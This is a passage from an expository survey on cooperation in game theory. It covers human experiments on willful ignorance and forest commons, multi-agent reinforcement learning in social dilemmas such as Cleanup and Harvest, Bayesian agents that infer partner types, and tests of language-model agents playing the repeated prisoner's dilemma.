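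Making guilt depend on what you know repairs the model. Suppose that leaving the stranger with $1 brings guilt worth 2 if you do it knowingly and none if you do it in ignorance. Not looking is then worth 6, while looking is worth only 5.5, because half the time you will learn that you have to choose B. Not looking is now the better choice, but the payoffs depend on the player's own beliefs, and Harsanyi's framework keeps payoffs and beliefs separate. The conscientious Claudia would have defected happily if someone had kept her from finding out that Laura cooperated.

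The original experiment was small, but *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of similar experiments, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. About 40 per cent of people avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. That is less than half the drop in the original experiment, but still large. The meta-analysis suggests that many people who avoid the information are looking for an excuse, since those who chose to find out behaved more generously than people who were told without asking. Others may be inattentive or not care.

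Refusing to look is a sign of good character in the envelope game, where Laura avoids learning what she could gain by letting Claudia down, and Claudia can see that she does. Here it is a sign of bad character, because these people avoided learning what someone else would lose. Nobody was watching them, so if they stayed ignorant to protect a reputation, it was their reputation with themselves.

### Forest users in Ethiopia

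Laboratory games are short, and students usually play them for small sums. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) connects a game to a resource that people depend on for their living. In the Bale region of Ethiopia, groups of villagers hold rights to stretches of forest on condition that they look after the trees. A member who cuts too many young trees gains at the expense of the rest of the group.

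In one study, 679 villagers from 49 groups played an anonymous public goods game in pairs. Each person said how much they would contribute for every amount their partner might give. People whose contributions rose with their partner's were classed as *conditional cooperators*. These answers reveal a person's type directly, which a single choice can't, because someone who gives nothing may be selfish or may just expect others to give nothing. About a third of the villagers were conditional cooperators, but the share ranged from none in some groups to 88 per cent in one.

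Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests, measured by the number of young trees per hectare. They also spent more time patrolling, which is unpaid work that benefits the whole group. The conditional cooperators seem to have protected the forest partly by limiting their own cutting and partly by watching for people who didn't limit theirs.

This is unusually good evidence that a motive measured in a game matters outside it. But it is still a correlation, and a healthy forest may also produce conditional cooperators, because villagers whose neighbours have kept the rules for years may learn to contribute when others do. The study also can't show that the villagers hold the beliefs about one another's types that a Bayesian equilibrium requires.

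In these studies, theory has been best at predicting the direction in which behaviour changes. It correctly predicts that people cooperate more when the game is longer, when temptation is smaller, when they are more likely to meet a reciprocator and when a disaster is more likely. It has been much less reliable at predicting how much they cooperate, because that depends on how many players are reciprocators, punishers or confused, which cannot be derived from the theory. It even gets the direction wrong when people punish those who contribute more than they do, trust a partner more after seeing his record, or turn down free information about the harm they may cause.

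## Simulations of learning agents in sequential, many-player dilemmas

The Ethiopian villagers could cooperate in the public goods game by naming a sum, but cooperating in the forest meant patrolling for hours and leaving young trees standing week after week. Computer scientists use simulated worlds to study this kind of cooperation, which takes many actions over time. The players are programs that learn by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Each learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation it may encounter.

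### From a table to a world

A *Markov game* extends the payoff table to such worlds. It consists of:

- a set of states, such as every possible arrangement of players and apples on a map;
- for each player, a set of actions and a view of the state, which may be partial;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions;
- for each player, a reward at every step, which depends on the state and everyone's actions.

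Player *i* tries to maximise the expected value of

*r*ᵢ(0) + *γr*ᵢ(1) + *γ*²*r*ᵢ(2) + …,

where *r*ᵢ(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures patience, as *p* did when Claudia and Laura met repeatedly. A payoff table is a Markov game with only one state. The learners usually start with less knowledge than any player in Harsanyi's theory. They don't know the rules or one another's rewards, and the simplest ones treat the other players as part of the landscape.

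*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) applies the word "cooperating" to whole policies rather than single actions, because a player may have many reasons for an action such as turning left. In its Gathering world, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while after two hits. Firing earns no reward in itself. Agents trained where apples were plentiful seldom fired, and those trained where apples were scarce fired often, so the researchers classed the first group as cooperators and the second as defectors.

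They then matched agents from the two groups in every combination and put the average rewards into a table. In this table, *R* is the reward when both cooperate, *P* when both defect, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector. The world is a *sequential social dilemma* if *R* is greater than both *P* and *S*, 2*R* is greater than *T* + *S*, and agents are tempted to defect by greed (*T* > *R*), fear (*P* > *S*) or both. The standard payoffs meet all these conditions.

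Gathering and Wolfpack, a world in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, can both produce the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma. But giving the agents larger neural networks made them defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The payoff table doesn't include how hard each behavior is to learn. In Gathering, defecting means aiming a beam at a moving rival, which is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder to learn, because the wolves have to hunt together rather than alone.

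More patient agents also defected more in both worlds, although patience helps to sustain cooperation in the theory of repeated games. In Gathering, this is because an agent that removes a rival benefits only later, when it has more apples to collect. The result is consistent with the theory, in which patient players can sustain cooperation but won't necessarily discover how. Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit".

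### Cleanup and Harvest

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues extended the definition to larger groups by replacing the table with a Schelling diagram. They introduced two five-player worlds, Cleanup and Harvest, that researchers still use.

In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in an orchard. Waste builds up in a river some distance away, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. At the start, the river is so dirty that no apples grow. Cleaning it earns no reward, and an agent that leaves to clean misses apples that the others can eat.

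In Harvest, an apple is more likely to grow back if others are near it. The chance per step is 5 per cent with at least three apples nearby, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none, so agents that strip a patch destroy it for the rest of the game.

Self-interested learners do badly in both worlds because they are tempted to free-ride and because they must connect what they do now with a result that comes much later, after many other things have happened. Eating the last apple in a patch brings an immediate reward, while the loss is the apples that never appear.

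### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a dislike of unequal rewards, adapted from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With two players, an agent that earns *r* while the other earns *r*′ has the utility

*r* − *α* max(*r*′ − *r*, 0) − *β* max(*r* − *r*′, 0).

The weight *α* measures something like envy, and *β* something like guilt. In larger groups, the agent averages these losses over all the others.

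With the standard payoffs and a guilt weight of *β*, exploiting a cooperator is worth 3 − 3*β*, so a weight above one third turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A weight of two thirds reproduces the conscientious Claudia's payoffs and therefore her threshold of one half for trusting Laura. Adding envy with a weight of 1 raises that threshold to 0.8, because envy lowers the payoff from being exploited.

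In Cleanup and Harvest, rewards arrive at different times, so the agents compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly removed large amounts of waste. Envy didn't help there, because fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining the others for overeating.

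Those fines were very wasteful, as punishment often is among people. They also required an unusually small sacrifice, since an agent gave up 1 to take away 50, whereas giving up 1 took away only 3 in the public goods example. Selfish agents could exploit those that felt guilt, so guilt worked only when most of the group felt it.

Delaying guilt or envy removed their benefit. Hughes and colleagues concluded that these feelings work partly as an early warning, because they make overeating or free-riding unpleasant at once, long before the apples run out.

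The weights on envy and guilt also have to suit the environment. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that inequity aversion failed even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They subtracted 3 from the standard payoffs and used the weights that had worked best for Hughes and colleagues, 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. The failure is unsurprising, because the guilt weight would have to be one third to make cooperation the best reply to a cooperator.

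### Moral theories as rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) built rewards from several moral theories in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Some agents judged by consequences and others by norms, and some had either one virtue or several combined. Pairs of agents learned by repeatedly playing the prisoner's dilemma, the volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt.

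Simple rewards of this kind, applied to the standard payoffs, show why it matters who is paired with whom:

| The agent's reward | Both cooperate | It cooperates, partner defects | It defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish: its own payoff** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Utilitarian: the total payoff** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Fair: 1 if payoffs are equal** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
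| **Kind: 1 for cooperating** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A utilitarian or kind agent does best by cooperating with anyone, so a selfish partner can exploit it in every round. A fair agent will defect on a selfish partner to keep the two payoffs equal. But two fair agents may settle on mutual defection, which satisfies them as much as mutual cooperation.

Suppose an agent receives its own payoff but loses 2 whenever it breaks a rule against defecting on someone who cooperated in the previous round. If its partner cooperated in that round, cooperating is better by 1 in the current round, whatever the partner does now. If its partner defected, defecting is better by 1. An agent that considers one round at a time will therefore copy its partner's last move, as a tit-for-tat player does.

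How the rewards differ in the behavior they encourage also depends on the game. In the stag hunt, a utilitarian should cooperate if its partner is more than 25% likely to cooperate, while the threshold for a selfish player is 50%. In the volunteer's dilemma, two kind agents will both help, as would two of Alger and Weibull's moral players, but two utilitarians need a way to settle which of them will help.

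Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, moved from pairs of agents to populations with mixed morals. Differences between agents can matter even without moral rewards. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that certain rules for choosing partners lead learners towards cooperation, but only if some members of the population cooperate more than others. If everyone cooperated equally often, an agent who left a bad partner would only find another who cooperated no more.

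Tennant's group later used utilitarian and rule-based rewards to train language models in repeated games, and found that the models applied what they had learned to similar games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too alike to show that the models had learned anything general.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated what a selfish player and a player with Alger and Weibull's *Homo moralis* preferences would do in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, then trained the language model GPT-4o on those choices. Both players had the same fixed beliefs, so in Harsanyi's terms they were two types that differed only in their payoffs.

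### What if agents can't see each other's rewards?

An agent needs to know what the others earn to feel guilty about earning more than them, or to maximise the total payoff. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see everyone's running total, so no agent was uncertain about how well the others were doing.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, also let agents see each other's rewards, but combined altruism with a preference for equality. With the weights they used in Cleanup, their formula gives an agent a value of 10 when it and its partner have 10 apples each, about 3.4 when the partner has all 20, and 0.05 when the agent has all 20.

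Pairs of agents played a difficult version of Cleanup in which half of all attempts to clean failed. Both agents did a substantial amount of cleaning in nine runs out of ten, compared with two out of ten for inequity-averse agents. The gap was smaller in the normal version, at six runs to three. Further tests suggested that altruism increased the amount of cleaning, while fairness led the agents to share the work.

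Altmann and colleagues propose another method, in which agents report their rewards to each other and use the reports to adjust the rewards they learn from. When one player repeatedly exploits another in the prisoner's dilemma, the adjustment swaps their payoffs. With the standard numbers, a cooperator then gets 2 or 3 and a defector gets 0 or 1, so cooperation is always better. It stays better if all the payoffs double or change by the same amount. But agents have to report truthfully and accept the adjustment, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false reports could undermine cooperation. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows how hard it can be to give people a reason to be truthful.

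Two methods from October 2026 do not use this information. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) have each agent learn to predict its own rewards, then use those predictions to judge how well the others are doing. For example, an agent that has received rewards for eating apples can infer that another agent eating one is being rewarded too.

They first tested this in Escape Room, where three of five agents must each pay 1 to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is therefore 17. Ordinary self-interested learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing, while the best of the agents that judged others by their own experience reached 17.

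The most productive group in Cleanup collected 1,530 apples. Its members could see the true rewards and cared about one another's success, but the poorest got no apples and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. A group of inequity-averse agents that had to estimate one another's rewards collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each member did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and got roughly a fifth of the apples.

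This group was fairer because its members estimated what each agent could expect to earn next, not because they didn't know the true rewards. With these estimates, they didn't mistake an agent cleaning the river for one falling behind. When agents could see only part of the map, the estimates became misleading and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. Agents that simply cared about the others, and used their estimates in a different part of the learning process, continued to cooperate.

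In Harvest, agents with access to the true rewards collected the most apples, but a single agent got nearly all of the extra ones.

Estimating others' rewards from one's own works best when the agents are alike. Mohamed and colleagues tested the method on agents that differed by making apples in Cleanup worth twice as much to two of the five. The agents still cooperated, and they shared more evenly than agents that saw the true rewards. However, no agent gave extra apples to the two that valued them more, even when the agents could see those values. The method also requires agents to see what the others observe and do during training. It does without much of the usual information, but it assumes that others' preferences match one's own instead of allowing for uncertainty about them.

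### Teaching a selfish partner to cooperate

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent for two-player games that learns from its own rewards and its partner's visible actions. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to each possible move, then estimates what the result would be worth if the two swapped places. It adds that value to its own to get a cooperative policy and subtracts it to get a hostile one. It starts with the cooperative policy, switches to the hostile one for a fixed time if the partner's behaviour falls too far short of what it expected, and then cooperates again.

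This is tit-for-tat adapted to policies. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) had introduced a similar way of switching, but its agents had to learn policies for both players beforehand. The new agent can learn while it is playing a self-interested learner, with these results:

| Game | Best possible total | Two self-interested learners | Self-interested learner with the new agent |
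|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 6 | 2 | 5.99 |
| **Stag hunt** | 8 | 4 | 7.98 |
| **Traveller's dilemma** | 20 | 14 | 16.8 |

(In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both get the lower number, except that the player who named it gains 2 and the other loses 2. Undercutting leads to an equilibrium in which both name 2.)

The new agent needed the threat of retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma. Without it, the agent averaged only 0.7 per round while its selfish partner averaged 3.7. Retaliation helped less in a small version of Cleanup. Two selfish learners earned a combined 14, a selfish learner and the retaliating agent earned 16, and a selfish learner and an agent that never retaliated earned 18. These differences are uncertain because there were only five runs and the results varied widely. Still, punishment may help little when the main difficulty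 is working out who should clean and who should pick apples.

### Does a moral reward assume the answer?

Simulations can show that a motive is enough to produce cooperation in a particular world. They are weaker evidence that it would do so elsewhere, since guilt was effective in Cleanup but not in Harvest. They also don't show that people cooperate for the same reason. Hughes and colleagues found that guilty agents would give apples away at their own expense, much as people share money with strangers in experiments. But Fehr and Schmidt's model already predicts such giving, so the match is only modest evidence that people and agents share a motive. The agents also learn very differently from people. Those in Gathering trained for 40 million steps, whereas participants in an experiment may settle on a plan within a few dozen games.

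Moral rewards, like moral payoffs, can be criticised as circular. Hughes and colleagues say that making agents maximise the group's total reward "assumes away the problem" of how individuals become altruistic. The objection also applies to guilt, but less strongly, because a guilty agent is still rewarded for the apples it collects.

However, a moral reward doesn't guarantee a moral result. Wei and colleagues also trained pairs of agents to maximise their average reward. In all ten runs of difficult Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other ate nearly all the apples, and together they earned about 40 per cent less than the pairs that were also trained to be fair. They did worse even by the utilitarian standard they were trained on, which would have been hard to predict from the reward alone.

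How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the simulation. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, wants to build machines with good character. In his approach, designers choose the values, and the simulation tests whether the agent learns habits that serve them. Someone trying to explain why people have a conscience can't take the values for granted in this way.

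The selfish partner is the most informative agent in Morri and colleagues' experiments for that purpose. Its reward doesn't depend on how anyone else does, yet it learns to cooperate because defecting stops benefiting it. The reciprocator still needs explaining, since its designers gave it an interest in its partner's position. Morri and colleagues mention 2019 research that addressed this problem by letting an evolutionary process select the motives of learning agents.

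## Simulations of agents that infer what kind of partner they face

Most of the learning agents described so far respond to what a partner does without forming a view of what kind of partner it is. Harsanyi's theory suggests how to build agents that do form such a view, but it usually assumes that everyone knows the probability distribution from which the players' types are drawn. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) considers this assumption unworkable for agents that meet strangers, since they can't be sure that a stranger's type comes from any distribution they know. Even if reasonable people ought to share a common prior, a machine that meets strangers may have no way to learn it.

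### A list of possible partners

One practical approach is to give the agent a list of guesses about how its partners behave. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) starts from a *stochastic Bayesian game*, which adds Harsanyi's types to a Markov game. A type here fixes a player's payoffs and how the player responds to everything that has happened so far. The agent knows the rules of the game and its own payoffs, but not which types the other players might have or how likely each type is.

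Their method, *Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination*, substitutes a list of types that the designer considers plausible. (Richard Bellman was a mathematician who showed how to plan by working out the value of each future situation.) After every move, the agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) states in this form:

Pr(*θ* | *H*) = *η* *P*(*θ*) × *π*(*a*₀ | *θ*) × *π*(*a*₁ | *θ*) × …

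Here *θ* is a type, *H* is the history of play and *P*(*θ*) is the agent's prior belief in that type. Each *π* is the probability that a partner of that type would make the observed move, given the history up to then, and *η* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The agent then considers the ways the game might continue, weights them by its beliefs, and chooses the action with the highest expected total payoff.

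Suppose an agent with the standard payoffs thinks its partner is equally likely to be a defector, a tit-for-tat player or someone who always cooperates. If the partner cooperates in the first round, the agent rules out the defector and assigns a probability of one half to each of the other two types. If the agent keeps cooperating, it can't tell which type it faces, because both behave identically towards a cooperator.

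With ten rounds left, the agent can cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 21 against either tit-for-tat or an unconditional cooperator. It can also defect once as a test, cooperate in the next round while it observes the partner's response, and then adapt. The test earns 20 against tit-for-tat and 29 against the unconditional cooperator, an average of 24.5, so the agent does better by defecting on a partner who has done nothing wrong. The agent needs no separate instruction to experiment, because the calculation already includes the value of learning the partner's type. The calculation also includes nothing to protect a partner who is too kind to retaliate.

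Against people, the same self-interested planning produced more cooperation than a rival algorithm did. At a science exhibition in London in 2012, 186 visitors each played two 20-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma, one against Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's agent and one against a program that learned how often people made each move. In more than 28 per cent of the agent's matches, it and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the rival program. The two programs earned about the same, but the combined payoff was significantly higher with the agent because the visitors earned more. Most of the types on the agent's list punished defection in some way, which gave it a reason to keep cooperating.

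The visitors also seemed to change type about every five rounds. Strict use of Bayes' rule works badly here because it permanently rules out any type that gives zero probability to even one observed move. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore add the probabilities of past moves instead of multiplying them, and give recent moves more weight.

### When the right type is missing

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) shows that an agent can keep failing if its list of possible partner types omits the true one. In one example, the agent must make the same move as a partner who alternates left, right, left, right, but the only type on its list alternates right, left, right, left. The agent makes the wrong move every time, always expecting the next one to succeed, and Bayes' rule can't correct its belief because the list contains no other type.

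An inaccurate list of types can also be harmless. Suppose one type on the list always goes right and another goes left, right, right. Neither matches the partner's overall pattern, but both go right on the second move, as the partner does. The agent therefore completes the task on that move, whichever type it believes the partner to be.

The agent can't tell from its beliefs whether any type on its list is correct. A probability of 99 per cent means only that one type fits much better than the others on the list. Albrecht and colleagues propose a separate statistical test, in which the agent generates moves from the type it believes in and checks whether the partner's real moves differ from them by more than chance would explain. If they do, the agent can look for new types or fall back on a cautious strategy.

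Even when the agent's list of possible partner types is complete, its designer must still choose a prior, the probability the agent gives each type before play begins. In simulations of 78 two-player games, the list contained ten types, always including the partner's true type, and the agent often identified it within three to five rounds. The prior still affected payoffs long afterwards, because it influenced the agent's first moves and the partner adapted to those moves.

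### When the private type is what someone wants

The types on these lists describe behaviour, but an agent can also try to infer the motive behind it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) describes *assistance games*, in which a person knows what they want and a robot doesn't, but the robot's payoff is the same as the person's. A robot that learns its owner loves jazz should therefore play jazz for the owner, not acquire a taste for it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the person may do something less rewarding now because it teaches the robot more. The best joint plan can be found by solving a planning problem for a single agent that can't see everything relevant. Since the two have the same interests, the person has no reason to mislead the robot, whereas Laura gained by understating what the boat was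 worth to her. These games therefore model how an agent comes to understand someone, but not how it decides whether to trust them.

### An agent that cares about its own kind

Trust is the central problem for the *Bayesian Reciprocator*, which Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed to explain how human cooperation might have evolved. ("Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others want and believe.) Its utility is

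*U*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + Σ *B*ᵢⱼ*R*ⱼ,

where *R*ᵢ is its own payoff, *R*ⱼ is the payoff of another player *j*, and *B*ᵢⱼ is its belief that *j* has this same utility function. The sum covers all the other players. A Reciprocator counts a player it is sure of as much as itself, and gives no weight to one it is sure is different. It begins with a belief of 0.5 that a new partner is a Reciprocator, and divides the rest equally among the other types in the simulation.

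Suppose Alice can pay 1 to give Bob 3, or keep her money. Bob is a Reciprocator, and thinks Alice has a 50 per cent chance of being one too, a 25 per cent chance of being selfish and a 25 per cent chance of being an altruist who values everyone's payoff equally. If Alice is a Reciprocator with the same initial belief about Bob, giving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to her, so she intends to give. An altruistic Alice also intends to give, while a selfish Alice intends to keep her money.

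Now suppose that players do the opposite of what they intend one time in ten, and that Alice keeps. A Reciprocator keeps with probability 0.1, an altruist with probability 0.1 and a selfish player with probability 0.9. Multiplying these by Bob's priors gives 0.05, 0.025 and 0.225, which add up to 0.3. His belief that Alice is a Reciprocator therefore falls to 0.05/0.3, or about 17 per cent. On his turn, giving is worth −1 + 3 × 0.17, or about −0.5, so he keeps too. With these payoffs, a Reciprocator gives only if it puts the probability that its partner is a Reciprocator above one third.

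The same action means something else if Bob moved first and kept by mistake:

| Alice's type | Bob's prior | Alice moves first and keeps | Bob has kept, then Alice keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| **Selfish** | 25% | 75% | 32% |
| **Altruistic** | 25% | 8% | 4% |

In the last column, Bob infers that his own move has made Alice suspicious, so a Reciprocator in her place would keep. He therefore treats her refusal as evidence that she is a Reciprocator, and he gives on his next turn. This returns Alice's belief that Bob is a Reciprocator to exactly 50 per cent, and she gives as well. Two tit-for-tat players taking turns would go on copying Bob's mistake until one of them made another.

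If Alice had instead given after Bob kept, he would conclude that she was probably an altruist (75 per cent). He would see only a 17 per cent chance that she was a Reciprocator, so he would keep his money the next time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a "parochial cooperator" because it cares only about those it recognises as its own type. It withholds help from the selfish, which seems fair, but also from people who differ only in being kinder. They compare types only by how much they value others' welfare, and suggest that if agents also compared tastes in things like food or humour, this might lead to hostility between groups.

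### What Alice thinks Bob thinks

To interpret Alice's refusal, Bob had to know what she believed about him. Harsanyi wanted to avoid this regress, and computer scientists often cut it off at a fixed depth. Even then, in Stenseke's example, an agent that considers four models of others at each of four levels has to solve 256 planning problems, each hard in itself. People seem to reason through far fewer levels. One set of experiments he cites put the average at about one and a half.

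When Alice and Bob have seen the same moves and both know it, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues replace the hierarchy of their beliefs about each other's beliefs with a single set of beliefs. Bob can treat Alice's beliefs as those of an outside observer who saw exactly what the two of them saw. The method needs more sets when different groups see different things, and ten players could require about a thousand in the worst case, one for each possible group.

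The shortcut works only if Bob knows what Alice believed before either of them moved. The model avoids Stenseke's objection by giving all the simulated players a shared prior, which real strangers lack. The shortcut also requires that the players have seen the same thing. In simulations where players met only once but watched one another's interactions, Reciprocators could still win when more than a fifth of actions were mistakes. But when players sometimes *misperceived* an action that everyone thought they had seen correctly, an error rate of 7.5 per cent was enough for selfish players to win.

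### Competing with tit-for-tat

A player using tit-for-tat needs to know in advance which action counts as cooperating. People are seldom told this, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a *Game Generator* that produces a new decision each time, randomly varying the number of options and how much each player gains or loses. For example, a player might choose between giving up 1 so that someone gains 3, giving up 2 so that someone else gains 7, and doing nothing. Players have to judge one another from the payoffs alone.

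Groups of ten players then evolved. At each step, one player copied another, usually one who had earned more, or occasionally switched type at random. Selfish players became the most common type when pairs met for only one or two decisions, and Reciprocators did when pairs met for three or more. With nine decisions, Reciprocators stayed ahead as long as fewer than about 30 per cent of actions were mistakes. They could also prevail among players who never met twice, if enough of the other players were watching.

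In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the older strategies can compete, the Reciprocator faced unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat, a more generous version of tit-for-tat, and several others. Without the Reciprocator, the most successful cooperative strategy depended on whether players moved simultaneously or in turn. When the Reciprocator was added, it was the most common strategy in both versions for nearly all the settings tested. The older cooperative strategies failed once the error rate exceeded 10 per cent, while the Reciprocator still won at rates of 20 to 30 per cent.

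Its advantage comes from weighing a partner's whole record. If Bob is 90 per cent sure of Alice, with the rest of his belief split equally between the other types, an unexpected refusal lowers his belief to 64 per cent and he goes on giving. The same refusal at their first meeting would have made him stop giving.

These results are strong evidence that inferring motives can be more successful than following a fixed rule, but the contest favoured the Reciprocator in two ways. Its list contained every type it would meet, so it never faced the trap that Albrecht and colleagues describe. The selfish players also considered only their payoff from the current decision. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. That holds for players who can't plan, but a selfish player who looked ahead could give while being trusted was useful, and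 then stop.

The model suggests that cooperators like Gauthier's might recognise one another by what they do. Unlike Alger and Weibull's moral players, Reciprocators can also succeed when partners meet at random.

### Learning to cooperate without being told who the partner is

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, mostly at Google, 2026) describes neural networks that played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and learned to raise their own reward. The researchers gave them neither a list of partner types nor any concern for others. Each payoff was 1 lower than in the standard table, which doesn't change the dilemma.

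Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had. Under two learning methods, the learners came to cooperate with one another.

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of this arrangement. Agents that trained only against other learners ended up defecting. So did agents that faced the full mixture but were told at the start of each game whether the partner was another learner or a fixed strategy and, if it was fixed, its five probabilities.

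They explain these results by *extortion*, rewarding a partner for cooperating while keeping most of the benefit. One extortion strategy from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' tournament cooperates 85 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 35 per cent after exploiting its partner and 50 per cent after being exploited, but never after mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, a partner who always defects against it ends up with 1 per round. If the partner always cooperates, the partner gets 1.4 and the extortioner gets 2.3. A partner who adapts will therefore learn to cooperate, even though the extortioner gains more.

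Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent against the random strategies alone. It learned to work out from the moves so far what it was facing, and to switch to the best response within the game. Researchers call such adaptation *in-context* learning, because the network itself doesn't change.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking advantage of its readiness to adapt.
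3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and further training strengthened the change.

In the full mixture, these stages occur together. The random strategies keep the agents adaptable, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners, and when learners try to extort each other, they move towards cooperation. An agent that knows its partner's identity doesn't need to adapt, so other learners have less influence over it. The shift from mutual extortion to cooperation was less reliable under one of the two learning methods, where some pairs moved towards cooperation and later returned to defection.

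This answers part of Stenseke's objection, because the agents work out a partner's strategy without a designer listing the possible ones. But the mix of partners they trained with acts much like a prior. They learned to deal with simple random strategies and with learners trained like themselves, and a new partner may not be of either kind.

As in the 1982 reputation result, removing doubt about the partner can bring defection back, but the doubt works differently here. An ordinary Laura cooperated to pass for a tit-for-tat player, whereas the fixed strategies in Weis and colleagues' mixture are random, and only about one in 100,000 has all five probabilities within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's. These strategies mainly make the learners adaptable, rather than giving them a good character to imitate.

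The players in the 1982 model also know which round is last and stop cooperating shortly before it. Weis and colleagues' game has a fixed end too, but they treat 100 rounds as practically endless for networks this small. One of their two methods plans only 15 rounds ahead, so for most of the game the end is too far away to affect its choices.

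## Tests of language-model agents

A large language model can play a game from a written description, whereas the networks in the last experiment had to train on the prisoner's dilemma before they could play it well. Researchers give the model the rules, a role and the moves so far, and it replies with its next move, often after some written reasoning. They call a model used this way a *language-model agent*.

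The rate at which language-model agents cooperate doesn't show whether they are responding to the game. Unlike a player who cooperates out of habit, one who cooperates for strategic reasons should behave differently when the end of the game is near, the partner changes or the stakes fall.

### The last of ten rounds

In April 2026 Affonso reported tests of 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Opus 4.6 met only scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano also met other language models. But in the first round, before either had seen an opponent move, Opus 4.6 already cooperated at least 99 per cent of the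 time and GPT-5 Nano less than 3 per cent.

Cooperation rates also varied widely between models from the same developer. GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI model, cooperated about half the time. The rate for Google's models instead rose, from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Results for one version therefore don't reliably predict results for the next.

These games had a known length of ten rounds. Three Claude models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) still cooperated in 56 to 59 per cent of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and over 54 per cent of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth.

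Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but they may also just be copying their opponents. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after one had defected. If about 59 per cent of its opponents cooperated in round nine, those two rates alone would produce a cooperation rate of 57 per cent in round ten. A player that copied its opponent and ignored the round number would produce the same results.

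Affonso likens Gemini 3 Pro's play to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described in 1982. But the play looks more like that of Claudia, the trusting partner in the three-round example, than that of an ordinary Laura, who was building a reputation and stopped one round earlier. With Affonso's main payoffs (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other), the best reply to tit-for-tat over ten rounds is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32.

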